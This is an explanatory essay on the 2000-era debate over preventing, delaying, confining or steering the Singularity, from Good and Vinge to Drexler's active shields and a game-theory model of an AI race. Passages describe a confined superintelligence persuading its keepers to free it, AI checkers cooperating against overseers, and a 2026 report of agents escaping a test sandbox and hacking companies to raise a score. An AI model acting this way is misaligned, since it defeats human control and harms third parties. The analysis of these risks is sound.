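# Delaying or Preventing the Singularity: The Policy Options Debated in 2000

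## What people in 2000 meant by the Singularity and by stopping it

The Singularity is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which then drives further progress. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the word this meaning. Around 2000, a small number of technologists, futurists and philosophers were arguing over what to do about it. Some wanted it as soon as possible, while others thought it might end the human race and asked whether anyone could stop it or at least delay it.

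Much of the argument took place on the email list of the Extropians, a movement around the philosopher Max More whose members hoped that technology would free people from ageing, death and other human limits. Eric Drexler, an engineer, had made nanotechnology famous with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* and then started the Foresight Institute to prepare society for it. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published his proposal to give up dangerous research, *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), in *Wired* magazine that April. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, replied in October with *Promise and Peril* (2000). He thought the technologies inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and oversight. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, was already writing about superhuman AI for academic readers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, twenty years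 old, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. Its mission, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to create a "Friendly" AI, one whose goals would stay beneficial to humans as it improved itself.

### Vinge's definition

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that become "awake", large networks that awaken together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human mind. Preventing the Singularity would require addressing all four, because a ban on AI research would close one route and leave the others at least partly open.

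People soon used the word "Singularity" for other things. In a letter printed in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* in March 2000 and reposted in *Re: What is the singularity?* (2001), Yudkowsky objected to calling every steeply rising graph a Singularity. He pointed out that one curve fitted to world population goes to infinity in 2029 but has nothing to do with intelligence. The distinction matters for policy because nobody can forbid a general acceleration of change, but somebody has to build a machine smarter than people, and a law could at least specify such a machine.

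The economist Robin Hanson tried to define the idea in 1998. He invited 34 people to comment for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and 13 did. In the open discussion that followed, which Hanson excerpted in *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), Vinge reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that progress after it would be harder for humans to understand than any before. Hanson gave up in some exasperation, writing that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

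Hanson had a point, since the definition doesn't specify a date, speed or outcome. Vinge did, however, think the most likely scenario was a very "hard takeoff", a sudden jump past human ability. He thought the second most likely was that there would be no Singularity, because programmers might never learn to manage software as complex as it would require.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea of a sudden jump goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued roughly as follows:

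1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
3. The better machines could design better ones still. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

A machine better than every human at everything would, almost by definition, also be better at designing machines, but the improvements would not necessarily come quickly. Yudkowsky's letter gives a half-serious argument that they would. If computing speed doubles every two years while humans do the research, then computers that do the research themselves might need two years for one doubling, one year for the next, then six months, then three, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, within which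 the speed would go to infinity. But this result depends on each interval being shorter than the last. If each improvement makes the next one harder by as much as it makes the designer better, the intervals stay equal and growth is steady. If the difficulty rises faster than that, progress slows.

In 1998 Hanson objected to Vinge that progress had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years although human brains had not become faster, and that computers had become vastly faster over the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of progress. Hal Finney, another member of the list, answered that computers still added too little to the world's total brainpower for the effect to show. His answer was reasonable, but in giving it he conceded that the evidence for an explosion had yet to appear. Hanson added that even if growth came to follow total computing power, the economy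 might double every two years or so, which was perhaps still too slow for what Vinge had in mind. The disagreement matters for policy because only a slow explosion would leave time to step in after it had begun.

Good himself wanted such a machine built, and he opened his paper by writing that human survival depends on its "early construction". He thought someone would probably build one within the twentieth century, but no one did. His best-known line is that the machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, but only if, as Vinge quotes him, it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Much of the debate in 2000 was about that condition.

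### Weak AI and strong hardware

AI in 2000 showed little sign of an intelligence explosion. Joy, who had helped design three microprocessor architectures, wrote that intelligent machines had always seemed very far off to him because the ability of machines to think was "so clearly absent". In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) called Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat had written nearly twenty years earlier, the best AI in existence. IBM's Deep Blue, the field's famous success, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess.

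Forecasters looked at hardware. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, had held for decades, and forecasters could extend the trend until it reached an estimate of the brain's computing power. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* He estimated the brain's power at 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second) by taking the computing power needed to do the retina's work and multiplying it by 100,000, because the brain is about that many times larger. As a check, he compared this figure with the chess computer Deep Blue, which he rated at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth as much, and suggested that Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

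Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, made a similar case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. Vinge said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. Joy had believed until 1999 that Moore's law might give out around 2010, but news of progress in molecular electronics persuaded him that it could run for another thirty years and make computers a million times as powerful by 2030. (A millionfold gain is twenty doublings, one every eighteen months.)

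These dates were less certain than they looked. Vinge reported that at a 1992 workshop, some participants put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while others suspected a gap of up to ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, the first gap takes twenty years to close and the second takes sixty-six. Enough hardware also does not make a mind by itself. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom reckoned that the best supercomputer would reach even the upper estimates of the brain's power before 2019, but admitted that the time needed for the software was much harder to analyse.

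Andrew Lias (2000), in *Re: Eliezer S. Yudkowsky' whopper*, a message to the Extropians list on 4 October, concluded sceptically that the Singularity might come in 2020, in 2520 or tomorrow. Eugene Leitl (2000), who replied in the same thread an hour later, thought this too harsh. He considered a date slightly after 2020 most likely and would be surprised if nothing had happened by 2050. Lias admitted the next day that he privately expected much the same, but he did not want people with an important warning to stake their credibility on a date.

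### Nanotechnology and gray goo

Many of these people expected molecular nanotechnology to arrive before superhuman AI, and some feared it more. This proposed technology would build objects atom by atom with tiny machines, which Drexler called assemblers. If an assembler could copy itself, the number of assemblers would double each round, and one would become about a billion after thirty rounds. In the "gray goo" scenario, such machines escape and convert living things into more machines. Drexler had warned in 1986, in a passage that Joy reprinted, that artificial "bacteria" could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, preferred the more exact term "global ecophagy", which he used in the title of *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*.

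Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years. Yudkowsky worried more about "nanowar", the large-scale military use of nanotechnology, than about an accident, and called it far more likely and far more deadly than gray goo. He expected such a war before 2015 and a self-improving AI only around 2020, in a message that den Otter (1999) quoted and disputed in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*.

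Drexler later retracted part of his warning. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reports that he published a paper that year arguing that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. That weakens the case for expecting an accident but does little to address the danger of deliberate weapons. By December 2026, nobody had built an assembler of the kind Drexler described. But in 2000 people sincerely expected one, and that expectation shaped what they saw as the downsides of delaying AI.

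### Prevent, delay, confine, steer

Lias wrote that the Singularity frightened him and that he would probably lobby for "some viable way to prevent it or even to safely delay it", if he thought one existed. Leitl replied that "we can't prevent it, we can (at best) delay it". Prevention and delay are different aims, and the debate included two others. People often discussed all four as if they would succeed or fail together.

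To prevent the Singularity, people would have to block every one of Vinge's routes to it, in every country, forever. Delaying it requires much less. A delay can be partial, lasting a few years or covering a few places, and it is worth having if somebody uses the time. A law against AI could serve either purpose, which is one reason the two get confused. When den Otter proposed outlawing AI, Yudkowsky answered that its creation was inevitable as long as humanity survived, so in his view the law could only delay it.

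Confinement assumes that a superhuman machine already exists. According to Vinge, Drexler held that people could surround such a machine with rules or physical barriers, examine its results and use them safely. Vinge thought this impractical. He also argued that competition makes it impossible to prevent the Singularity, but he believed that humans, who would set it off, have some freedom to choose how it starts, even if the right choice is hard to identify. Lias also saw no alternative to the Singularity and wanted to approach it deliberately. He asked whether AIs should come before enhanced humans, whether controls on them were possible or even advisable, and what would dispose them to treat everyone else well. Leitl noted that this approach assumes initial conditions affect what follows. He thought they did, though if they don't, people can only watch.

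An argument against one aim may therefore not apply to the others. Someone can be sure that prevention is hopeless and still favour a ten-year delay, or reject any delay and still care a great deal about steering.

Prevention and most kinds of delay require someone with the power to impose bans, and governments appear to have had no policy on superintelligence in 2000. The evidence for this is indirect. Yudkowsky, who had strong reasons to watch for regulation, discussed it only as a future possibility and knew of no group that directly opposed his immediate plans. Vinge's example of a law against thinking machines came from a novel. Joy called public discussion of the dangers of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics "clearly inadequate".

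### When a delay is safe

The word "safely" in Lias's message implies that a delay must remove more danger than it adds. A delay removes some danger if people use the time to make the eventual machine less risky, but it also exposes them to whatever else can go wrong while they wait.

Let *a* be the chance of disaster if superhuman AI arrives now, *b* the chance if it arrives after the delay, and *w* the chance that, in the meantime, some other disaster strikes that an earlier Singularity would have averted. Going ahead gives humanity a 1 − *a* chance of survival, and waiting gives (1 − *w*)(1 − *b*), so waiting is better only if *w* is less than (*a* − *b*)/(1 − *b*). For example, if the delay cut the risk from AI from 40 percent to 20 percent (invented numbers), waiting would be better as long as the risk from those other disasters was below 25 percent. If the delay does not make AI any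 safer, *a* equals *b*, and any risk of another such disaster during the delay makes waiting the worse choice.

Yudkowsky thought that *w* was very large. In a message of 12 March 2000, which Daniel Ust (2000) quotes in *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, he granted that people could delay AI, but only until a "nanocatastrophe" killed most of the Earth's population or all life in the Solar System. In *Re: making microsingularities*, Yudkowsky (2001) also saw little benefit in a deliberately slow Singularity, except that the programmers would have longer to work with the AI while it was still near human level. That extra time may matter a lot, though, because studying a nearly human AI before it becomes superhuman could make *b* smaller than *a*.

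Ust added asteroids, nearby supernovae, sudden ice ages and biological terrorism to the dangers of waiting. Most of these risks are small over a decade or two and would hardly change the calculation. But he also mentioned dying in a car crash, which is a risk to an individual rather than to humanity. For people who hoped that the Singularity would make them immortal, every year of delay raised the chance that they would die before it came, even if humanity as a whole was safe. Leitl made this argument openly, saying that he expected to live about another sixty years, that a malignant Singularity could kill him only once, and that a gentler one might let him live forever. Lias shared the hope but replied that a malevolent machine could do worse than kill people.

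## Drexler's list of ways to stop or control a dangerous technology, 1986

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* listed seven possible responses to self-copying assemblers and thinking machines, fourteen years before Joy's essay. Four would stop the research. Scientists could refuse to do it, a country could outlaw it, all countries could agree to ban it, or one power could suppress it everywhere by force. The other three would let it continue. The democracies could race ahead alone, keep a balance of power with the Soviet Union, or develop the technologies jointly with it. Drexler thought none of the seven would work by itself, and he combined parts of most of them.

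Drexler judged the options largely by their effect on the "leading force", his name for whoever develops assemblers first, probably an organisation under some government's control. He assumed there would be a leading force.

### Four ways to stop the research

Drexler gave personal restraint a few lines, arguing that most people do no research anyway and that if some researchers refrain, others will continue the work.

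Drexler spent longer on local suppression, his term for laws against the research in one city, country or alliance, because he expected the idea to attract many people. He thought it worse than useless. A popular movement can stop research only where the people hold power, so at best it would halt research in the democracies and give the lead to a more repressive state. He granted that unilateral nuclear disarmament makes some sense, because nuclear weapons cannot police a country and its people can still resist an occupier. But assemblers and AI could be used to rule people as well as kill them, so a country without these technologies would have no way to resist. He also expected campaigns for local suppression to waste activists' energy and make enemies of researchers who shared their worries.

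The strength of this argument depends on how close the nearest rival is. A country that leads by ten years can stop for five and still be ahead. Drexler didn't estimate the gap, but he believed the democracies led in software and biotechnology and could stay in front, which suggests they had at least some time to spare.

A verifiable worldwide ban seemed more promising to Drexler, but he saw two obstacles that nuclear arms control doesn't face to the same degree. First, negotiators would find it hard to define what to ban. Nuclear weapons can be defined by the rare isotopes they require, but biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, as ordinary computing leads to AI, and each step brings medical, military and economic benefits, so there is no natural place to draw the line. Second, compliance would be hard to verify. Reactors and weapons systems are large, so inspectors can at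 least limit the size of a secret force, but replicators (machines that copy themselves) would be microscopic and AI software is intangible. Drexler asked how anyone could be sure that "some hacker in a basement" was not on the verge of a breakthrough.

For AI, the difficulty of defining the technology has remained a stronger objection than the possibility of developing it in a hidden basement. Training the leading systems of 2026 takes huge data centres, which are much easier to find, although people can still copy and hide the finished software.

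Suppression by force would require one power to conquer and occupy nuclear-armed rivals. If it succeeded, it would have enormous military power, a record of using it, and every opportunity to develop the forbidden technologies itself. It would also have to watch the whole world forever. If it missed something, the threat would appear in a world where nobody had been free to work openly on defences.

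Drexler concluded that all four ways of stopping research seemed bound to fail. He still wanted activists to press for "selective, intelligently targeted delay" to hold back particular threats until people had prepared for them.

### Three ways to go ahead

An all-out effort by the democracies would avoid handing the lead to anyone else, but it would need too many people for too many years to stay secret. Soviet analysts would hear of a hidden military programme and fear a decisive weapon, and their leaders might attack while they still could.

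A balance of power had kept some peace for four decades, partly because a country could fall several years behind in technology without losing a war. Drexler thought that fast-copying assemblers or advanced AI would remove this margin, since "a lag of a single day could be fatal". This is at least arguable for assemblers that double in number every few minutes or hours, but it holds for AI only if an intelligence explosion is extremely fast, which Good's argument does not establish.

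Drexler defended joint development with the Soviet Union, which sounds the least realistic of the seven options. He argued that in arms control each side tries to hinder the other and has reason to twist the words under negotiation, while partners in a joint project want the same result and can discuss it in mathematics and engineering diagrams. The two countries had already flown a joint space mission in the mid-1970s. He added that a ban would require a relationship as close as full cooperation, because each side's experts would have to inspect the other's laboratories constantly to verify it.

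Drexler objected to sharing the technology because equal strength does not guarantee stability. Two gunmen with drawn weapons are equally strong, but whoever shoots first can win. Sharing would arm both sides without protecting either, and would do nothing about other countries, hobbyists or accidents.

### Active shields and the case for leading

Drexler's remedy was the active shield, an automatic defence made of nanomachines that would find and destroy dangerous replicators, somewhat as white blood cells attack germs. He called the shield active because a fixed wall can keep out small replicators but not an intelligent enemy who studies the wall. A shield would have to cope with anything such an enemy could design.

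Drexler expected dangerous replicators to become possible before a shield against them. A dangerous replicator is much simpler to design than a system that can stop it, as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system, and people would need assemblers to build the shield. Kurzweil later wrote in *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* that a nanotechnology immune system must be in place before gray goo becomes possible. If Drexler was right about the order, nobody can quite meet that condition, and there will be a period of danger that people can only try to survive.

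He proposed several ways to get through it:

- Limited assemblers would make only the products built into their programs and would copy themselves a fixed number of times or not at all. People could have cheap houses and computers without having a machine that makes weapons.
- Sealed laboratories, each about the size of a thumb, would let anyone experiment with free assemblers in a space no wider than a human hair. Breaking the seal would set off a charge that burned the contents.
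- The leading force could destroy its records of how it made the first assemblers, so that others would have to find the way again.

Drexler called these measures "no more than delaying tactics". They would reduce the reasons for an independent project and make it harder, but he expected that someone who wanted power would eventually start one. He thought only universal policing "on a totalitarian scale" could prevent this indefinitely, and that such policing would be about as dangerous as the replicators.

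During the delay, engineers and hobbyists would test attacking and defending machines against each other inside the sealed laboratories, and later test the best shields in Earthlike surroundings in space. Drexler also expected help from AI. If automated engineering systems worked a million times faster than human engineers, the defenders might be able to explore nearly every physically possible threat. His defence against nanotechnology therefore relied on advanced AI, and a successful ban on AI would have removed much of the defenders' advantage.

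Drexler's reasoning favors leading the development of assemblers over trying to stop it. If somebody will eventually build dangerous replicators, only a shield can stop them, and building a shield takes assemblers, then people who want to be safe have to develop assemblers far enough ahead of anyone hostile to finish the shield. A movement that slowed down the careful developers would reduce that lead, which is why Drexler counted blocking research among the "deadly pseudo-solutions". He wanted the democracies to stay far enough ahead to be cautious, to work through open institutions with strong checks and balances, and to offer the Soviet Union a part.

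Drexler never quite reconciled this plan with his own objections to force. He wrote that opponents would probably see no advantage in attacking as long as the democracies did not threaten any government's control of its own territory. But in the previous chapter he expected the leading force to gain an overwhelming military advantage for a time and, if the outcome of an arms race was in doubt, to use its strength to keep any opponent from catching up. Rival governments would have had good reason to fear this. It would also make the shield much easier to build, because the shield would face only what attackers could assemble in secret.

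The wrong people could also follow the advice, because any government that thinks itself trustworthy can reason in the same way, and two such governments will race. In a paper for a Foresight Institute conference, Mark Gubrud wrote that such a race would shorten the time for decisions and probably end in large-scale war. He favoured international arms control with verification and collective security, but admitted that it would take unprecedented cooperation and restraint. The democracies might not act together either. The chapter *Policy and Prospects* in *Unbounding the Future*, a later book that Drexler cowrote, describes a scenario in which Japan leads, Europe follows with hostility, the United States hurries to catch up, and all sides start military programmes, some of them secret.

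### Joy's objection to the shield

Joy had enjoyed *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s, but when he reread it in 1999 he found some of its safeguards naive. He wrote that the shield would be extremely dangerous, because "nothing could prevent it from developing autoimmune problems" and attacking the biosphere. He also argued that people could not build shields against robotics and genetic engineering in time, and that even if they could, the side effects of developing them would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop. He therefore saw giving up the research as the only realistic choice.

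"Nothing could prevent it" is a very strong claim, and Joy did little to support it. His footnote to the sentence concerns David Forrest's argument that strict legal liability cannot govern nanotechnology because no developer could ever pay for a destroyed biosphere. That argument has no bearing on how likely such a disaster is.

Still, the worry is reasonable, and it follows from Drexler's own analogy. He had offered the immune system as evidence that molecular machines can defend against molecular invaders, but immune systems sometimes attack the bodies they protect. Any detector can miss an invader or attack something harmless, and making it more sensitive usually reduces the first kind of mistake but increases the second. A shield against replicators that could destroy all life in days would have to be very sensitive. Animal species have also survived countless failures of individual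 immune systems, but a shield that failed could ruin the only biosphere there is.

Drexler's partial answer was to build shields with redundant parts and independent designs, and to test them at length before release. Such tests would expose a shield that often attacked harmless organisms, but they might easily miss one that did so only once in a century, or only after encountering something absent from the trials.

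Foresight's *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (Peterson, Miller and Duettmann 2017) came nearer to an answer by proposing a shield made of many units that monitor one another and act at once against any that malfunctions. The design would be open for anyone to examine. Mutual monitoring would help if one unit failed alone, but much less if all the units had the same flaw, because they would then not detect anything wrong.

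Drexler had also pointed out that nobody had suggested a plausible alternative to shields. A contributor to Nanotechnology Now (2004) called shields "seemingly suicidal" but admitted to having been troubled that they had nothing better to propose. The lack of an alternative is awkward for critics who think a ban would fail, but it doesn't make shields safer.

### How far the reasoning carries over to AI

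Drexler discussed assemblers and AI together. His arguments about competition apply to both, but his arguments about safety depend much more on the properties of assemblers.

Drexler thought containing simple replicators would be "no great challenge" because they would not be intelligent or designed to escape. Engineers could make them depend on a synthetic "vitamin" found only in the laboratory, or give them counters that stop them after a set number of copies. In its later guidelines, the Foresight Institute similarly asked nanotechnologists to give up machines that can self-replicate in nature, as Communications of the ACM explained. An AI more intelligent than its keepers could look for ways around such limits.

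The sealed laboratory applies even less well to AI. Drexler designed it to let information out while keeping dangerous objects in. But an AI is itself information, and any answers the laboratory releases give it a way to influence the people who read them.

Drexler also wanted replicators that could not evolve. Most computer programs fail when changed at random, and he expected computer-controlled replicators to do the same. He made an exception for specially designed AI programs such as Eurisko. Preventing an AI from evolving would make it useless because, as he wrote elsewhere, a genuine AI must form, vary and test ideas, without which it would be "stupid, stubborn, or insane".

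For AI, Drexler relied instead on checks and balances. Many systems with different designs would examine one another's work, as institutions and scientists do, and he thought this could make AI trustworthy "at least by human standards". If ten checkers each miss one dangerous plan in ten, and their failures are independent, all ten will miss only one in ten billion. That advantage disappears if they all have the same blind spot. Drexler knew this about hardware and insisted on independent designs. It is much less clear that AI systems would fail independently, especially if they learned from similar material or could gain something by cooperating against the people who relied on them.

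### Later views at Foresight

Drexler and his colleagues became more modest about nanotechnology. In *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, another chapter of *Unbounding the Future*, they gave "a clear yes" to the question of whether well-meaning people could use nanotechnology safely, but "an apprehensive maybe" on keeping the peace. Drexler later told GiveWell, for *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, that the technology he had in mind did not include a universal assembler that could make any possible object.

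Drexler also turned to the risks of AI, and the EA Forum's *Eric Drexler* identifies his approach as Comprehensive AI Services. Peterson and colleagues describe related proposals he made in 2015 and 2017, in which people would use many highly capable systems, each restricted to particular problems, and delay building a single general agent at least until they had solved AI safety. These proposals are much closer to selective delay than to a race for the lead.

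Peterson, Miller and Duettmann kept the active shield but gave up the idea that one side should build it first. They wanted all parties to commit in advance to releasing it simultaneously, so that nobody would have to trust a single institution. People can design and simulate both the shield and the weapons before anyone can build assemblers, which gives them time to prepare. But that period also gives each side a reason to strike first, since even a peaceful government may fear that another will finish sooner and attack. The three authors thought it unlikely that anyone would successfully use the time for safety, and wrote that they saw "no simple answer". Drexler had wanted the democracies to keep a comfortable lead, and the problem of the two gunmen returns without one.

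On AI, they argued for spreading power. Civilisation, in their view, is already a superintelligence made of people, companies and machines with different aims, and it serves human interests fairly well because none of them can dominate the rest. New AIs should join it in large numbers, work for many different owners and restrain one another. They took the United States Constitution as a model because its designers tried to prevent tyranny rather than specify a perfect government. Duettmann was still discussing centralised and decentralised AI in 2025, including the risks of the decentralised kind, on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How Will We Cooperate with AIs?*

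The plan depends on secure computers, since an AI that can break into any system will not be bound by limits that others set. Peterson and colleagues rightly argued that if a correct mathematical proof shows a program has no way in, the proof holds however clever the attacker is. But the proof covers only what it describes. They acknowledged that the hardware might contain a hidden flaw and that an AI might persuade its keepers to release it, though they found it implausible that keepers would be so gullible. They also doubted that companies would adopt secure systems if these ran even slightly slower.

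A sudden takeoff is harder for them to deal with. They agreed with Bostrom that it was more likely than a gradual one, and more dangerous. They replied that anyone able to choose the first superintelligence's goals should also be able to prevent it from taking over, and could distribute the technology widely instead. But a developer who could choose the machine's goals might well refuse to distribute the technology, because that would mean giving up an enormous advantage to rivals.

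## Vinge's argument that competition makes prevention impossible, 1993

Vinge expected competition to defeat attempts at restraint, whereas Drexler had hoped that careful developers could get far enough ahead of their rivals to take their time. Vinge made his argument in "Can the Singularity be Avoided?", a section of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. The argument is only a few sentences long, but it recurred in the debate, and Max More used a version of it against Joy in 2000.

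### The argument in steps

Vinge began with the possibility that there would be nothing to prevent, since the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had both argued against the idea of thinking machines. With its steps written out, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Superhuman machine intelligence may be technically impossible. In that case nobody needs to prevent it.
2. If it is possible, every advance in automation on the way to it gives an economic, military or "even artistic" advantage to whoever has it.
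3. These advantages are so compelling that when some people forbid an advance, by law or by custom, others will make it anyway.
4. A ban therefore "merely assures that someone else will get them first".
5. So if the Singularity can happen, it will, even if every government in the world understands the threat and is "in deadly fear of it".

Vinge added to step 1 a forecast that, if the sceptics were right, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody would manage to automate the increasingly complex work of designing better machines. People would have very powerful computers that never "woke up". This might look like a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress.

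By May 2026, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80 percent of the code that the company added to its own software, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. In November he still thought that models could not build their successors without human help, though they might be able to in the near future, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 for the Singularity still looks reasonable.

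The argument therefore depends on steps 2 to 4, and step 2 is weaker than it looks. Automation usually benefits whoever adopts it, but Vinge's argument requires this to be true of the last advance too, which is a machine that its owner may be unable to control. Vinge himself wrote that such a machine would not be humankind's "tool", any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. A government that believed this would have much less reason to want one.

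Vinge could have replied that nobody would recognise the last advance in time. He expected the Singularity to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who caused it, who might think they were only adjusting some parameters. If each new system looks like a slightly better product, competitors will keep building the next one despite their fear of the final one. This is a good reply, but it means ignorance is as much to blame as competition. People in deadly fear might well decide to stop well short of the danger.

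Step 4 also depends on there being a "someone else". Vinge's conclusion follows easily if one country bans the research and the others are free to continue. But if all countries ban it, somebody has to cheat, and he didn't say who would or how they would get away with it. Vinge (1993) repeated the claim almost word for word, without adding evidence, in *Technological Singularity*, a shorter version of the essay for the magazine *Whole Earth Review*.

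Vinge's argument would also not apply to a power with no rivals. In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, the novelist David Brin described a story in which conservative robots who fear human transcendence might work for thousands of years to prevent a human Singularity. No such power existed in 1993, and Drexler had already explained why creating one would be dangerous.

### Confinement and intelligence amplification

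Vinge had two objections to Drexler's idea of confining a superhuman machine. He thought physical confinement would fail because a much faster mind would find a way to influence its keepers. If it thought a million times faster than they did, it would live through a year in about half a minute of their time, and it would eventually think of "helpful advice" that would also set it free. He also thought that built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous kind.

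Both objections depend partly on competition. Keepers could ignore everything a confined machine told them, but then they would gain nothing from it, while a less cautious rival would benefit from its own machine.

The commercial objection assumes that buyers care more about ability than about safety. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on science and technology, argued nearly the opposite in a September 2026 post, which appears in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He wrote that the market already punishes models that behave unpredictably, and that trading some power for reliability is good business. This is plausible when an unreliable machine mostly harms the customer who bought it, but much less so when the harm falls on everyone else, because the customer then has little reason to pay more for a safer one.

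Having ruled out prevention, Vinge considered how to steer the Singularity. He explored "intelligence amplification" (IA), which means using computers to make people more intelligent instead of building a separate artificial mind. He thought IA was very likely an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because engineers would only have to build on human minds that already work. In his view IA was already happening, since a PhD with a good workstation could probably get a perfect score on any written intelligence test.

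Most of Vinge's suggestions were modest. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, and he wanted software that would take guidance from its user as well as give it. He also proposed portable network access and programs that would make a group more effective than its individual members. He imagined direct connections between brains and computers in the more distant future. He thought the Internet was advancing faster than anything else on his list and might produce the Singularity first.

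Intelligence amplification (IA) fits Vinge's argument better than a ban does because nobody has to give up an advantage to pursue it. Competition would therefore speed it up. But IA would not slow AI down. Vinge expected each field to help the other, and he said explicitly that he was not proposing less money for AI research.

Vinge had also hoped that IA would be clearly safer, but he admitted that he could not show it. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Because humans have millions of years of deadly competition behind them, he thought that a mind built from scratch might be much kinder than an amplified human one. He was sure only that his proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options.

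### A game with two countries

Vinge did not write his argument as a mathematical game, but a simple one shows what it depends on. Suppose that two countries must each decide whether to stop work on superhuman AI or to race for it. These invented numbers show how good each result is for the country making the choice:

| | The other country stops | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 3 | 0 |
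| **Race** | 4 or 2 | 1 |

If both countries stop, each gets 3. If both race, each gets only 1, because they hurry and take risks. A country that stops while the other races gets nothing. Racing alone is worth 4 to a country that thinks a lone win would be safe and enormously valuable, but only 2 to one that thinks winning is dangerous because the winner might lose control of the machine.

When the payoff for racing alone is 4, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the other country stops, racing gives 4 and stopping gives 3. If the other country races, racing gives 1 and stopping gives 0. Both countries therefore race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by stopping. Vinge's argument describes this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

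If racing while the other country stops is worth 2, a country still does better to race if the other races, but it now does better to stop if the other stops, so its choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Let *p* be the chance that the other country stops. Stopping is then worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Stopping is better when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, which is when *p* is greater than one half.

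More generally, if a lone win is worth *v*, a country does better by stopping when *p*, the probability that its rival also stops, is greater than 1/(4 − *v*). If *v* is 2.5, the country would need to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will stop. If *v* is 3 or more, stopping is never the better choice, even if the country is certain that its rival will stop.

Vinge's conclusion therefore holds only if governments believe that a lone win would be fairly safe or, if they don't, distrust one another. Governments in deadly fear of superhuman AI should be less inclined to believe in a safe win. In the extreme case, everyone thinks it will destroy both countries whoever builds it. Racing together is then no better than losing, so both are worth 0, and stopping is never the worse choice. Step 5 is thus weakest in the situation Vinge used to dramatise it. For the step to hold there, governments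 would have to fear a rival's machine more than their own, which is quite possible but is a different fear from the one he described.

It also matters whether the countries can monitor each other. Suppose a lone win is worth 4, and each country stops as long as the other does but starts again if it catches the other racing. A country that races in secret gets 4 if it wins alone, and 1 if its rival notices in time and joins in. If the chance of being caught in time is *q*, secret racing is worth 4 − 3*q* on average. When *q* is greater than one third, that is less than the 3 it would get from stopping. So even countries that think a lone win is safe may have reason to stop, if they can detect secret racing reliably and early enough to catch up.

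Vinge's argument is stronger when there are more competitors. If each of ten rivals independently has a 90 percent chance of stopping, the chance that all ten stop is only about 35 percent. If one racer is enough to spoil the agreement, a country that values winning alone at 2 should then race, even though it has good reason to trust each individual rival.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In 2026 many of the people building the most advanced AI said it might escape human control and asked for a slowdown. Their conduct partly tests Vinge's claim about deadly fear.

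Anthropic suggested a temporary slowdown in June. In July its competitor OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the Internet and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,171 signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

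The employees wrote that "each company—and country" was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Vinge had said much the same, but the employees didn't think the situation was hopeless. They thought the world lacked the tools to slow everyone down together, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, though not to pause.

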